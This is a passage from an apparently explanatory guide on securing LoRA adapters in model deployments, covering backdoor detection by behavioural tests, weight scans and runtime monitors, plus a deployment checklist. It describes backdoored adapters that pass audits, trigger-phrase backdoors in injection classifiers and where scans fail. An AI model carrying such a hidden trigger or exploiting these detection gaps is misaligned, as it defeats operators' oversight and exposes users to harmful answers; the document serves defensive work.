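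Operators can use these checks to rule out unsuitable adapters, but not to establish that an adapter is safe. An adapter could specify the right base model, have a normal size and still contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

Testing each adapter separately isn't enough either, because adapters that look safe individually can weaken refusal when combined. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that an adapter can pass an audit on the full-precision base model but misbehave once the operator quantises that model. As a defence, they propose running the same audit on both versions and looking for new errors on the quantised one.

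### What behavioural tests and weight scans detect

A behavioural test for backdoors runs the adapted model on many prompts and looks for suspicious changes in its answers. Lelle (2026) tested this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, using adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. Some had a backdoor that made them label malicious prompts as harmless if they contained a trigger phrase. These adapters still classified about 95% of ordinary prompts correctly, so an accuracy test would not have exposed them.

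Lelle tested adapters for backdoors by putting varied phrases in front of malicious prompts and recording which phrases changed the classifier's label. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On 34 adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights, the AUC was 1.00 when some of the test phrases resembled the trigger and about 0.92 when none did. In the latter case, with the threshold set to avoid false alarms, the test caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters.

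The same threshold worked on a related model with 7 billion weights and on a small Llama model, though the Llama test covered only four adapters. The choice of test phrases matters a great deal. When the trigger used more common words, one of the test's two scores failed completely unless the phrases were close to the trigger. A chat model would probably be harder to test than these classifiers, because its answers vary much more than one-word verdicts.

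A weight scan looks for unusual patterns in A and B without running the model, so it can be used without knowing the trigger. Lelle measured how unevenly each adapter's update was spread across the model's matrices. This measure had an AUC of 1.00 on the 1.5-billion-weight model but only 0.65 on the 7-billion-weight one, where differences between random seeds affected the weights more than the backdoor did. The threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

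In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) got better results with a classifier trained on 20 measurements of each adapter's attention updates. It correctly classified every unseen adapter for three models with about 2 to 3 billion weights. But it has nothing to measure if an adapter changes only the MLP, where Lelle found the strongest causes of the backdoor.

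Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied adapters trained towards worse behaviour, with no trigger. Paul trained 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Those trained using DPO with the preferences reversed, which rewarded the more harmful answer, complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy adapters. A classifier trained on the weights separated healthy adapters from altered ones without error, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance.

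That perfect result came from only 11 test adapters, so the true error rate could be as high as about 24%. The healthy adapters came from supervised training, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise DPO. When Paul tried a DPO-trained classifier on adapters built by inserting directions from the model's activations, it rated every one as healthier than every DPO adapter (AUC 0.00). Those adapters made the model write nonsense, so anyone who ran them would have noticed a problem, but the scan alone would have been misleading.

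Operators can also watch for backdoors while an adapter is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors the 5% of an adapter's locations that it ranks as most informative, and rejects prompts that cause a spike in the adapter's activity there. Its tests covered 75 backdoored adapters, including some with triggers that made the model accept harmful requests. An operator who uses such a monitor should measure how many harmless prompts it rejects as well as how many attacks it stops.

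An alarm from any of these tests is a good reason to reject an adapter. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the adapter is safe, especially if its base model, rank or training method differs from those used to develop the test. When an adapter affects safety, training it in-house on known data is safer than relying on a scan of someone else's.

### A deployment checklist

No single measure covers all of these failures. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that a defence built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. An operator should therefore combine measures that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

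| Measure | What it guards against | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Load only files with approved hashes and signatures | Altered or substituted files | Ordinary security practice, with a small supporting test by Li and colleagues |
| Check the adapter's base model and the size of its update | Unsuitable or empty adapters | Evidence from *Audit Before You Merge* |
| Block adapter changes at run time and all unneeded endpoints | Removed or replaced adapters | Ordinary security practice, recommended by vLLM and Red Hat |
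| Refuse service if the safety adapter is missing | Unprotected answers | Ordinary security practice |
| Run known test prompts at start-up and during use | Adapters that load but don't work properly | Limited evidence that short tests catch inactive adapters |
| Retest every combination at the precision users get | Interference and damage from quantisation | Experimental evidence |
| Log the file hashes, strength and adapter activity for each request | Faults that the configuration doesn't show | Ordinary security practice, with some evidence that settings and activity can differ |
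| Keep an earlier approved version ready | A bad update | Ordinary security practice |
| Scan adapters from other people | Some known kinds of backdoor | Evidence from small studies |
| Filter prompts and answers separately | Harmful answers after the adapter fails | Evidence on filters, but not on this combination |

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since approval, while a digital signature shows who approved it. The approval should cover the base model, tokenizer and configuration as well as the adapter. Red Hat also recommends recording who trained an adapter, on which base model and with what data. If that data turns out to have a problem, the operator can find every adapter trained on it.

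If the safety adapter fails to load, the gateway should return an error and stop sending requests to that server. This will cause occasional outages. A company that can't tolerate these outages can keep a second server ready with the adapter merged into its model.

The start-up prompts need careful selection, because the base model may refuse many of them too. Without its adapter, Mou and colleagues' Llama model gave harmful answers to only 18.3% of WildJailbreak's prompts. Suppose an operator sends 20 of these prompts at random and raises an alarm after any harmful answer. If the adapter is missing, the chance of no alarm is

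(1 − 0.183)²⁰ ≈ 1.8%

A working adapter, with its rate of 0.45%, would still cause a false alarm in about 9% of such tests. Prompts that the base model always answers and the adapted model always refuses would make a better test. The operator can also record the adapted model's next-token probabilities when approving it, and compare them at every start-up. A large difference could reveal an adapter running at the wrong strength or on the wrong base model, even if the model still refuses. Testing a few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would show whether the adapter had become too strong.

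While the service is running, the operator should send these prompts directly to each copy of the model. Suppose a service has 20 copies, one of which lacks the adapter, and its traffic system sends each request to a copy at random. The operator would need 59 test requests to have a 95% chance of reaching the faulty copy. Testing each copy directly takes 20 requests and is certain to reach it.

Logs should come from the adapter's own computation where possible, because Huang and Singh found that a gate's setting doesn't always show whether a module ran. Each entry should also identify the copy of the model that answered, so the operator can find every user affected by a fault.

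A rollback should restore the earlier adapter together with the base model and settings it was tested with. The earlier version may lack a recent fix for a jailbreak, so the operator may need to block that attack at the gateway until a corrected adapter is ready.

Filters can limit the harm when other safeguards fail. If Zibakhsh and colleagues' classifier also caught 83.6% of the unsafe answers from Mou and colleagues' unprotected Llama model, the attack success rate would fall from 18.3% to about 3.0%. Attackers could succeed more often by looking for prompts that get past both the model and the filter.

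If the filter is also an adapter on the same server, a loading fault that removes the safety adapter could remove the filter too. The filter should therefore run as a separate service with its own copy of a model, and the gateway should hold back any answer that the filter hasn't checked.
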